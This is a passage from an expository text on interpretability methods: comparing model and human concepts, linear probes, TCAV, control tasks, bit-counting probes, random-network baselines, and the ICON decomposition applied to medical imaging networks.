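The models' choices also depended on fewer dimensions than people's. It took 7 to 13 dimensions per object to recover 95–99% of the human map's performance, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT-3.5's map and 2 to 10 for Gemini's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found something similar in judgements of emotional situations. A classifier could tell pairs of emotions apart with 94–97% accuracy from eight language models' answers, and 76% from people's. It relied on about three or four dimensions for the models and nine for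 people. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, six dimensions were enough to capture GPT-4o's choices among materials, though it agreed with people on only 47% of triples, where chance is 33%.

The human map in Du's study pools thousands of people. If each person attended to a few dimensions, and different people attended to different ones, the pooled map would look richer than any one person's. A model with a less rich map may therefore not have cruder concepts than an individual person. Comparing the model with individual people would help to settle this.

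### Human categories inside the model

Researchers who can see a model's activations can compare them directly with human categories. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) did this for Llama 3 70B. The model's representations predicted which item people would pick as the odd one out, but with less than 67.7% accuracy, the highest possible given how often people disagree with each other.

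Shani and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They digitised three classic psychology studies, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took vectors for the items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Some vectors came from the input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. Others came from the hidden layers while the model processed "This is a robin" and similar sentences. They sorted the vectors with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. They set *K* to the number of human categories.

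They scored the match by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. Choosing the best layer by the same score they report inflates the result a little.

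The lower figure, 0.45, is harder to accept because an appendix lists input-layer scores for most of the models, and none is above 0.29. That table probably contains a mistake, since it also gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. The models seem to agree with human categories more than they would by chance, but the 0.45 is doubtful until somebody explains the discrepancy.

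Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models capture typicality. They measured how close the vector for "robin" is to the vector for "bird", did the same for the other items, and compared the resulting order with human typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT-large reached 0.38 on one of the three datasets, and Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.44. The captions of the results tables describe a different measure, the distance from an item to the centre of its group. The two measures may disagree, because the vector for "bird" may be some distance from the centre of the vectors for individual birds. Whichever measure they used, the researchers tested only one kind of distance. They did not ask the models which birds are typical, and a model could answer well using information that this distance doesn't capture.

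Comparing distances can also miss a category entirely. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares how BERT-large and GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open model, represent sentences on different subjects. In GPT-OSS-20B, sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare were 1.41 times as far from each other as from sentences of their own kind. For hateful tweets and other tweets, the ratio was 1.01, and Ponde and colleagues conclude that the separation had collapsed.

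A ratio this close to 1 can occur even when activations separate the two groups almost perfectly. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each activation. Suppose they all vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and hateful tweets differ from the rest only along one direction, by four standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the groups would sort about 98% of tweets correctly. But the average squared distance between two tweets would be 5,760 within a group and 5,776 across groups, so the ratio of distances would be about 1.001. Real activations vary far less evenly, but the example shows why a distance averaged over the whole space can't establish that a model lacks a category.

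### Whether models compress more efficiently than people

Shani and colleagues claim that language models organise concepts more efficiently than people do. They measure efficiency by the sum of bits and distortion, with *β* = 1, where a lower total is more efficient. The groups that k-means made from a model's vectors always had a lower total than the human categories. From this, the researchers infer that models favour statistical compression while people keep richer, less compact concepts.

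The comparison is unfair to the human categories. K-means groups items to minimize distortion in a given space, and the score measures distortion in that same space. Nobody adjusted the human categories to fit that space.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line by how much they fly, with the bat at 0, the robin at 1, the mouse at 10 and the dog at 11. K-means with two groups puts the bat with the robin and the mouse with the dog, for a distortion of 0.25 and a total of 1.25. A biologist groups the three mammals together and leaves the robin by itself, for a distortion of 18.5 and a total of 19.3. If the line instead represents ancestry, with the robin at 0, the bat at 10, the mouse at 11 and the dog at 12, the biologist's total drops to 1.3, while the total for the flying and non-flying groups is 13.6. Which grouping has the lower total therefore depends on whether the animals are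 placed by flight or by ancestry.

K-means would find tighter groups than the human ones even in a network with random weights, so this test cannot show that training made the model efficient. A fairer test would form groups in one model's space, then score both those groups and the human categories in another model's space. One could also score the models' groups in a space built from human similarity judgements, such as the odd-one-out map.

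Shani and colleagues also report that efficiency did not predict performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was −0.20, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.39. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found that how close a model comes to optimal compression predicts performance on many benchmarks. They measured compression against what the model needs to predict the text that follows, which gives "optimal" a definite meaning. That standard gives no reason to call human categories inefficient, since people don't form categories to predict text.

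### Tests of whether a model keeps the right situations apart

There is no correct way to group household objects, but some tasks dictate categories. In the board game Othello, for example, two different series of moves can lead to the same position, and a player who understands the game will treat both series alike from then on.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses only a model's outputs to test whether it has learned a system's states. The test is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, under which two sequences lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A model that has learned the states should therefore accept the same continuations after any two sequences that reach the same state. If two sequences reach different states, the model should accept at least one continuation after one sequence that it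 rejects after the other.

The length of the continuations matters because short ones can miss a model's errors. For example, a taxi might be able to turn left or right at either of two corners, but left twice only at the first. A model that confuses the corners will pass a test that checks only one turn. The study found this failure in a model trained on random routes through a city. When the researchers compared routes that ended in the same state, the model scored 100% with one-move continuations and 50% on the full test.

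An Othello model trained on artificially generated games passed the tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. When the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves, the first model still played almost perfectly legal games, but the second failed immediately. Perhaps the championship games contained too few unusual positions for the model to need to track the whole board.

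*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a model learns something new, using what it calls an inductive-bias probe (not a probe in the sense of a classifier on activations). The researchers trained a model to predict the paths of planets, which it did very well. They then trained it further on a few examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet. By Newton's law, doubling the distance quarters the force. If the examples show a force of 1 at distance 1 and 1/4 at distance 2, a model that already organises orbits in Newton's way should easily predict 1/9 at distance 3. A model that draws a straight line through the two examples would predict −1/2, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away.

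When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the orbit model's predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. This is good evidence that the model does not use Newtonian forces, but it may still have a sensible description of orbits. Kepler described planetary paths as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force, and a model that tracked the shape of each ellipse could predict positions well without using forces.

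### What answers cannot settle

The orbit model shows that a model can give good answers for reasons very different from the ones people would give. This can also happen with everyday categories. One model might pair tomato with milk because both are food, and another because both are found in a kitchen. A triple that includes a dish sponge could distinguish the two models, but only an auditor who had thought of the kitchen explanation would include one.

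The odd-one-out map has a more general version of this problem. Its predictions depend only on the products **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ, which stay the same when the whole map is rotated. Turning the earlier example by 45 degrees changes tomato from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and milk from (1, 2) to (−0.71, 2.12). Their product is still 2, and every predicted choice is the same, but the axes no longer correspond to "food" and "drink". The method rules out this rotated map by forbidding negative weights, and it also favors maps with many weights near zero. Most of Du's dimensions reappeared when the researchers refitted the maps from new random starting points. This shows that the choices, combined with these two features of the method, produce stable dimensions, but the model itself may use others.

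Du and colleagues could check the answers of two open models against their activations. They calculated the similarities among 48 objects once from each model's choices and once from its activations. The two sets correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. For Qwen2-VL, the similarities from choices matched human ones much better (a correlation of 0.70) than those from activations did (0.42). Some of that gap may arise because the researchers took Qwen2-VL's activations from the part that processes images, whose output the rest of the network still has to process before the model answers.

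## Reading labelled concepts out of activations

Training a probe is the easiest test when an auditor can see a model's activations and already has a concept in mind. Most probes for concepts that people care about are fairly accurate. How much the auditor can conclude from that accuracy depends on how they built the probe and what they compare it with.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one layer of the melanoma network encodes rulers. The auditor collects photographs with and without a ruler, labels them 1 and 0, runs each one through the network and records the activation **h** at that layer. The network itself stays fixed. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, which together form a vector **v**, and a constant *b*. It estimates the probability of a ruler as

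*p* = σ(**v**·**h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A computer adjusts **v** and *b* to minimise the average of −log *p* over the photographs with a ruler plus the average of −log(1 − *p*) over those without.

If a layer has only two numbers and the fitting gives **v** = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, a photograph with the activation (2, 1) scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which σ turns into a probability of 88%. A photograph with the activation (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives a probability of 27%. If only the first photograph shows a ruler, the probe is right about both.

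The auditor then tests the probe on photographs not used to train it. This matters because a layer usually has far more numbers than the auditor has photographs, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, on a network that classifies everyday photographs. When trained on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without, every probe classified all 100 correctly. On new photographs the average accuracy was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

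A perfect fit also leaves the direction of **v** undetermined, because many directions separate so few photographs equally well, and different fitting procedures give different ones. A simpler method, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this worked well with few photographs but did not improve with more. If 99 of 100 ruler photographs also show ink, the one without ink barely changes the average, whereas a fitted probe can give it more weight.

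### Concept vectors and TCAV

The direction **v** is a concept vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim and others, used such vectors to test whether a concept matters to a particular output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors. One might test whether its "doctor" score depends on whether the person is a woman, which a map of important pixels would not show.

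The method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts from the gradient ∇*f*ₖ(**h**), which lists how fast the score for class *k* rises as each number in the activation increases. For an input *x* with activation **h**, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*f*ₖ(**h**)·**v**.

If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this happens. If the gradient for one melanoma photograph is (0.5, 0.2) and the concept vector for "ruler" is (0.8, −0.6), then *S* = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so this photograph counts toward the TCAV score. If *S* is positive for 80 of 100 melanoma photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

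The score does not measure the size of the effect. A vector that raises the melanoma score by a negligible amount for every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it greatly for 60 out of 100 photographs and lowers it slightly for the other 40 gets 0.6. A score of 0 or 1 can also be meaningless. If the rest of the network took a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient would be the same for every photograph, and nearly any direction, including a random one, would score 0 or 1. An auditor therefore needs a null test, such as comparing the score with those of vectors fitted to random sets of photographs.

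Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a version of TCAV with a "dog" vector on a network with 1,000 classes, 117 of them dog breeds. For each class, they counted how often a step towards "dog" raised the class's score, using photographs of dogs rather than the class's own photographs. The step raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes about half the time, as one would hope. But in several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out from the other classes, even though concepts generally become easier to decode in later layers. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore give a worse concept vector.

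TCAV comes closer than a probe's accuracy to measuring how much a model relies on a concept, because it measures how the output responds to changes in the activations. However, it only covers tiny changes along the concept vector, and if that vector mixes rulers with ink, the score can't separate their effects.

### How strong a probe should be

A probe is a simplified description of a layer, so choosing one means trading simplicity against how well it describes the layer. A linear probe is simple but can miss a concept. Suppose a layer represents each photograph as two numbers. Photographs with a ruler are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and photographs without one are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers can classify all four.

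A strong probe has the opposite weakness, because it can work out the concept by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could detect rulers even from the raw pixels, so its success is weak evidence that the network itself represents rulers.

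"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studied parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe can learn that "walk" is a verb by recognising the word, even if the activation contains nothing about grammar. To measure this, the paper used a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

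| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so it used its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Reducing it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

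*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for any new word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe's own ability to learn. Its prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. To predict random tags, a probe must identify the word, and the activations help it do so. Low selectivity may therefore mean that words are easy to identify from the layer's activations, not that the probe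 is too strong.

The choice of control may matter less in practice than this dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with control functions, which critics of control tasks had proposed as an alternative, and found that the two largely agreed for English, French and Spanish. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

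### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a probe yet for the first block of *t*₁ labels, so with *K* possible labels each one costs log₂ *K* bits. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block, and so on:

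*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − sum over later labels of log₂(probability that the current probe gives to the correct label).

Suppose there are 100 photographs, half of which show a ruler, and the sender transmits 10 labels, then 30, then 60. The first 10 take one bit each. If a probe trained on those 10 gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 every time, the next 30 labels take 9.7 bits. If a probe trained on all 40 gives it 0.95, the last 60 take 4.4 bits, for a total of 24.1. Suppose another concept is harder to learn, so that the probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.5 after 10 labels but also reaches 0.95 after 40. The labels for this concept take 44.4 bits, even though both probes end with the same accuracy.

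Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which explicitly sends the probe's weights and the bits for the labels that the probe does not predict. Each weight is sent with only as much precision as it needs. A concept that requires a complicated probe therefore takes more bits to encode.

They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with both codes, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives the results for the online code. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the model takes account of the sentence.

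| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The researchers then varied the size and depth of the probe. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of 10 versions, but the real tags took fewer bits in all 10.

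The remedies give different results for which layer represents parts of speech best. Layer 1 is best by bit count. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Parts of speech are easiest to read from layer 1, but their advantage over word identity is greatest at layer 2, where word identity is harder to recover. The bit counts show the same pattern, since random tags take 5.4 times as many bits as real ones at layer 1 and 6.2 times as many at layer 2. An auditor who reports a "best layer" should say which comparison produced it.

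### Concepts found in untrained networks

Even a simple probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this by running 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe on the activations predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. The paper also correlated the main patterns of variation in each layer with the labels, deliberately without correcting for multiple tests, and found several "significant" correlations.

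That correction would remove the correlations, but the probe could still succeed because the words themselves carry sentiment and even a random network passes them on. The network gives each word its own vector, so reviews that contain "wonderful" probably all shift in the same direction, and the probe can learn that direction from the labels.

The paper then compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random versions. Training may still have added something, since the advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might confirm it. But an auditor who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited BERT with a concept that was already in the text.

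For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and randomised everything except its word vectors. A probe could predict about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from those vectors alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. The word vectors seem to contain a rough map already, which the trained layers refine.

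Counting bits makes the contribution of training easier to see. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's weights above its word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. Bit counts can still mislead, though. In a task about which phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one, while the online code was shorter for the trained network, as expected.

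A probe that does better on a trained model than on a random network still doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), as summarised in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, found that a probe can detect properties a model never uses, such as some that come from its word vectors.

### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

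A probe can also detect something real in the activations other than the concept on its label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately trained probes to do this. After training a probe for "horse", they collected 50 photographs without horses that it had wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained another probe to distinguish these from ordinary photographs without horses. None of the second probe's training photographs contained a horse, but probes trained this way averaged 74% when tested on the real concepts, compared with 81% for normal probes.

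The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of the normal probes' accuracy comes from spurious cues, such as grass around horses.

This experiment probably overstates the problem, because the researchers chose misleading photographs that lay far along the normal probe's direction. A new probe trained on them would tend to find a similar direction even if that direction tracked only horses and the photographs had ended up there by chance.

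Their test with new backgrounds is more convincing. When they kept the objects but replaced everything around them with random scenes, the normal probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Some of this fall may be because the network handles such odd pictures badly. Probes trained to match the object's outline started lower but lost less accuracy, falling from 63% to 59%. Images of what the vectors responded to also support the researchers' conclusion. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

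Photographs that show rulers without ink, or ink without rulers, do the same for the ruler probe, but they only protect against cues the auditor has thought of. A concept that is correlated with several others needs a more systematic method.

### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a probe responds to in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced part of each model's computation with features that people can inspect one at a time, then traced which features contributed to the probe's score for each text.

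In Gemma, the most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared for 87 of 100 texts and was almost equally active for favourable and unfavourable ones. It seems to detect that the text is a film review, not whether the reviewer liked the film. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, even when they were part of a name. Much of the toxicity probe's score came from two features in the first layer that respond to insults about people's intelligence and to swear words and slurs. The researchers had used paired texts to separate toxicity from keywords, so this suggests the separation was incomplete. One important feature for truthfulness responded to place names. This suits a dataset with false statements like "The capital of France is Berlin" but would be of little use for detecting lies about other subjects.

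To trace probe signals through training, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic properties on two Pythia models, each saved at 19 points. They also measured how much of the gradient of the model's prediction error lies along each probe's directions. As in TCAV, the gradient shows how a small change in the activations would affect the result.

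The researchers' Concept Energy score compares how much of the squared gradient a concept's direction captures with the average for a random direction, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and then subtracts the same measure for a control task. In a layer with 1,000 numbers, a random direction captures 0.1% on average. If the concept's direction captures 0.8%, which is eight times as much, it scores 3 before the subtraction. If the control task scores 1, the concept's final score is 2.

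Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For parts of speech, Concept Energy later declined while the property remained easy to decode. An auditor who probes only the finished model would miss this history. The order fits the idea that pressure to predict text shapes these directions before probes can read them well, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other.

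### What a good probe result allows an auditor to say

Suppose a linear probe for rulers is 95% accurate on new photographs, stays accurate when ink and rulers appear separately, and is clearly more accurate than probes on networks with random weights. The auditor can then conclude that, for photographs like these, the layer separates photographs with a ruler from those without along a single direction, and that training improved the separation. A poor result supports a weaker conclusion, because the concept may be absent, may need a nonlinear probe, or may be in another layer.

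Neither result shows how the network uses the ruler. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then explains what the platform did about it. A model may correctly continue with "removed" while a toxicity probe scores high. The score correctly reflects the abuse in the text, but an auditor who took it as a sign that the model was about to produce abuse would be wrong. When the researchers removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity score in Gemma, the score fell from 103 to 41 and the next word never changed. Removing the features that contributed to both the score and the next word lowered the score about as much, to 37, and changed the next word for 38% of the texts. So some of what the probe reads affects the output, but the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how much.

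## Telling a concept the model uses from one that is merely correlated

When Rane and colleagues audited the network that estimates age from brain scans, employment status had the second-highest probe score of the 30 concepts on their list, after age itself. As with rulers and melanomas, a correlation could produce such a score even if the network doesn't use the concept, because retired people are older.

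Medical data are full of correlated concepts, such as age and retirement, so an auditor who tests one concept at a time ends up with a long list of concepts that the network may never have used. Comparing the network with random networks doesn't help much, because training makes the layer better at separating ages and therefore also better at separating the retired from the employed. The auditor could look for people who break the pattern, such as retired 45-year-olds, but there may be very few of them, and with 30 concepts there are 435 pairs to test this way.

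### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON decomposition, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given all the others. The auditor adds the outcome (what the network was trained to predict, such as age) to the list as one more concept. A computer then rescales every concept and every number in the layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and does the following:

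1. It finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the layer's numbers that vary together as strongly as possible. Statisticians call this technique partial least squares.
2. It subtracts what these two sums account for and repeats the search on the remainder. The new component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The search stops when another component would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and layer.
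3. For each component, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. It then uses them in that order to predict the layer's weighted sum, and credits each concept only with the variance that the concepts before it did not explain.
4. It adds up each concept's credit over all the components and divides by the total variance of the layer. The variance that no concept explains is the unexplained share.

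The concepts' shares and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so the auditor can compare layers and follow a concept from the input to the output.

Suppose a layer has only one number, with a variance of 1, and that sex and income have a correlation of 0.5 in the auditing dataset. In case A, the number equals 0.8 × sex plus random noise. Its covariance is 0.8 with sex and 0.4 with income, so sex goes first and explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Income then adds nothing, although alone it would have explained 0.4² = 16%. In case B, the number equals 0.5 × sex + 0.4 × income plus noise. Its covariance is 0.70 with sex and 0.65 with income, so sex again goes first.

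| Method | A: sex | A: income | B: sex | B: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept tested alone | 64% | 16% | 49% | 42% |
| ICON | 64% | 0% | 49% | 12% |
| Partial *R*² (only what a concept adds after all the others) | 48% | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Shapley values (average over both orders) | 56% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

ICON gets case A right, but in case B it gives sex four times as much credit as income, though the layer depends on them almost equally. Rane and colleagues deliberately assign all the shared variance to the strongest contributor, because the data can't determine which concept it belongs to and this rule reduces false alarms. However, the rule can understate a concept that the network does use. The result can also be unstable when two concepts are nearly tied. If another sample of patients happened to put income slightly ahead in case B, income would get 42% and sex 19%. The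 weights from the first step show which concepts overlap, and an auditor would do better to report those concepts as a group.

### Tests with a known answer

Rane and colleagues first tried ICON on simulated pictures of coloured shapes. Of their 100 concepts, 15 influenced the pictures, and 60 of the others correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and used the process that had generated the pictures to calculate each concept's true share of the variance in a layer. Each audit used 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the differences between the true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.22 means that 22% of the credit went to the wrong concepts.

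At two internal layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, partial *R*² had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, compared with an increase of at most a fifth for ICON. ICON also needs less data, which matters when a doctor has to label every image. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial *R*² needed about 5,000 to do as well at one of the internal layers.

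The simulation suits ICON in two ways, though. The true answer was a share of variance, which probes and concept vectors aren't designed to measure. Also, the 15 real concepts were independent of one another, so the simulation resembles case A and doesn't test case B.

The skin-cancer experiment is closer to a real audit. The researchers trained ten networks after inserting the microscope-lens artefact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs, then audited all ten on the same images. As exposure increased, the artefact's share at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. The networks' behaviour changed too. Averaged over the diagnoses, the most exposed network's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher on test photographs with the artefact than on clean ones.

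The 43% is the artefact's share of the variance explained by the 18 listed concepts (nine artefacts and nine diagnoses), not of the output's total variance. In the network trained with the artefact on 40% of melanomas, those concepts left about 42% of the output's variance unexplained. If the unexplained share was similar in the most exposed network, the artefact accounted for roughly a quarter of that network's total output variance.

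Next, the researchers audited the clean network, which had never seen the artefact, on photographs in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers, however strong the correlation, while the probe's score for it reached 12% of the total for all the concepts. In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, one version of TCAV gave the timestamp scores from 0.5% to 11% on datasets that differed only slightly.

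Rane and colleagues count every such score as a false alarm, because a network can't have learned to use an artefact that wasn't in its training data. That seems mostly right, but an unfamiliar object that covers part of a photograph could still change the score. Comparing the clean network's scores with and without the artefact would show whether this happens.

### Binge drinking and brain age

In real research, nobody knows the true shares, so Rane and colleagues followed up ICON's results with other tests. They used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the same kind of list for two networks.

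The first network classified people as binge drinkers or people who never binge. It was right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex and, once sex was taken into account, almost none to binge drinking, although the accuracy alone might suggest a faint trace of heavy drinking in the brain. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking, body mass index and other health measures highly too.

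Sex had a correlation of 0.23 with binge drinking in these data. With groups of about equal size, someone who knew only each person's sex could guess correctly about 61.5% of the time, so the network could have reached its 60% accuracy using sex alone. When the researchers trained a new network on people among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Because this was a different network, its result mainly shows that the scans offer little else to learn from. Together, though, the figures are strong evidence that the first network relied on sex. They don't show which anatomical difference between men and women it picked up, and "sex" is only the closest match on the auditor's list of concepts.

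The second network, which estimates age, had an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its estimates to real age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined. The researchers took the concepts that either method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and checked them in two ways.

They first built test groups in which a concept no longer correlated with age. If the network used blood pressure as a stand-in for age, its error should grow in such a group. For the six concepts they could test this way, the average error changed by at most 0.07 years, which was not significant. They could not test employment status, which had the highest probe score, because the youngest age bands had no retired people.

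Rane and colleagues then checked whether the network's estimate still tracked each concept after removing everything that age and the other seven concepts could predict. The three concepts that passed the corrected significance threshold were also ICON's top three after age: scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency. They take this as a sign that even ICON's tiny scores mean something. The match is weaker than this suggests, because blood pressure only narrowly missed the threshold of 0.00625, with a *p*-value of 0.0065, and scanner table position, fourth on ICON's list, showed no sign of an effect. The evidence that the network makes little use of any of these concepts is much stronger than the evidence for ICON's ranking of them.

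The remaining 22% matters more than those tiny scores. Researchers are interested in the brain-age gap, the difference between the network's estimate and a person's real age, because it might reveal diseases that age the brain. ICON's 22% is nearly all the variation in the estimates that real age doesn't explain linearly. So the audit is some evidence that scanner settings or income don't produce the gap, at least linearly, but it doesn't show what does.

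### A large share of a layer may matter little

A concept's share of the variance in a layer doesn't measure how much the output depends on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classified each input twice, once by an easy feature and once by a hard one. It learned both classifications perfectly. In the last layer before the answers, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. An auditor who ranked features by their share of the variance would call the hard one minor, although it completely determined one of the two answers.

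Easy features account for a larger share of the variance in a network's representations, partly because networks tend to learn them first. In the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), training a network on the hard feature first reduced the difference. Hard features can also take several forms inside a network, which spreads their variance over more directions. The paper therefore distinguishes the variance a feature explains from its "computational role", meaning what it contributes to the output.

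The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. At the earlier of the two internal layers in Rane's simulation, concepts that affected the pictures but had nothing to do with the outcome held 72–84% of the true importance. At the output, they held 1–2%. Even a perfectly accurate ICON score at the earlier layer would therefore have directed the auditor mostly to concepts the network was about to discard. Rane and colleagues advise following each concept through the layers instead of relying on any single layer. The output layer is the best guide because no later layer can discard a concept, but even there ICON only measures association.

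### Race and age in chest X-rays

Networks can detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can't do, and researchers have argued for years over what this means. In an influential early study, researchers trained networks to detect disease, found that they could predict race from the networks' activations, and concluded that such networks probably use race in their diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

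They froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

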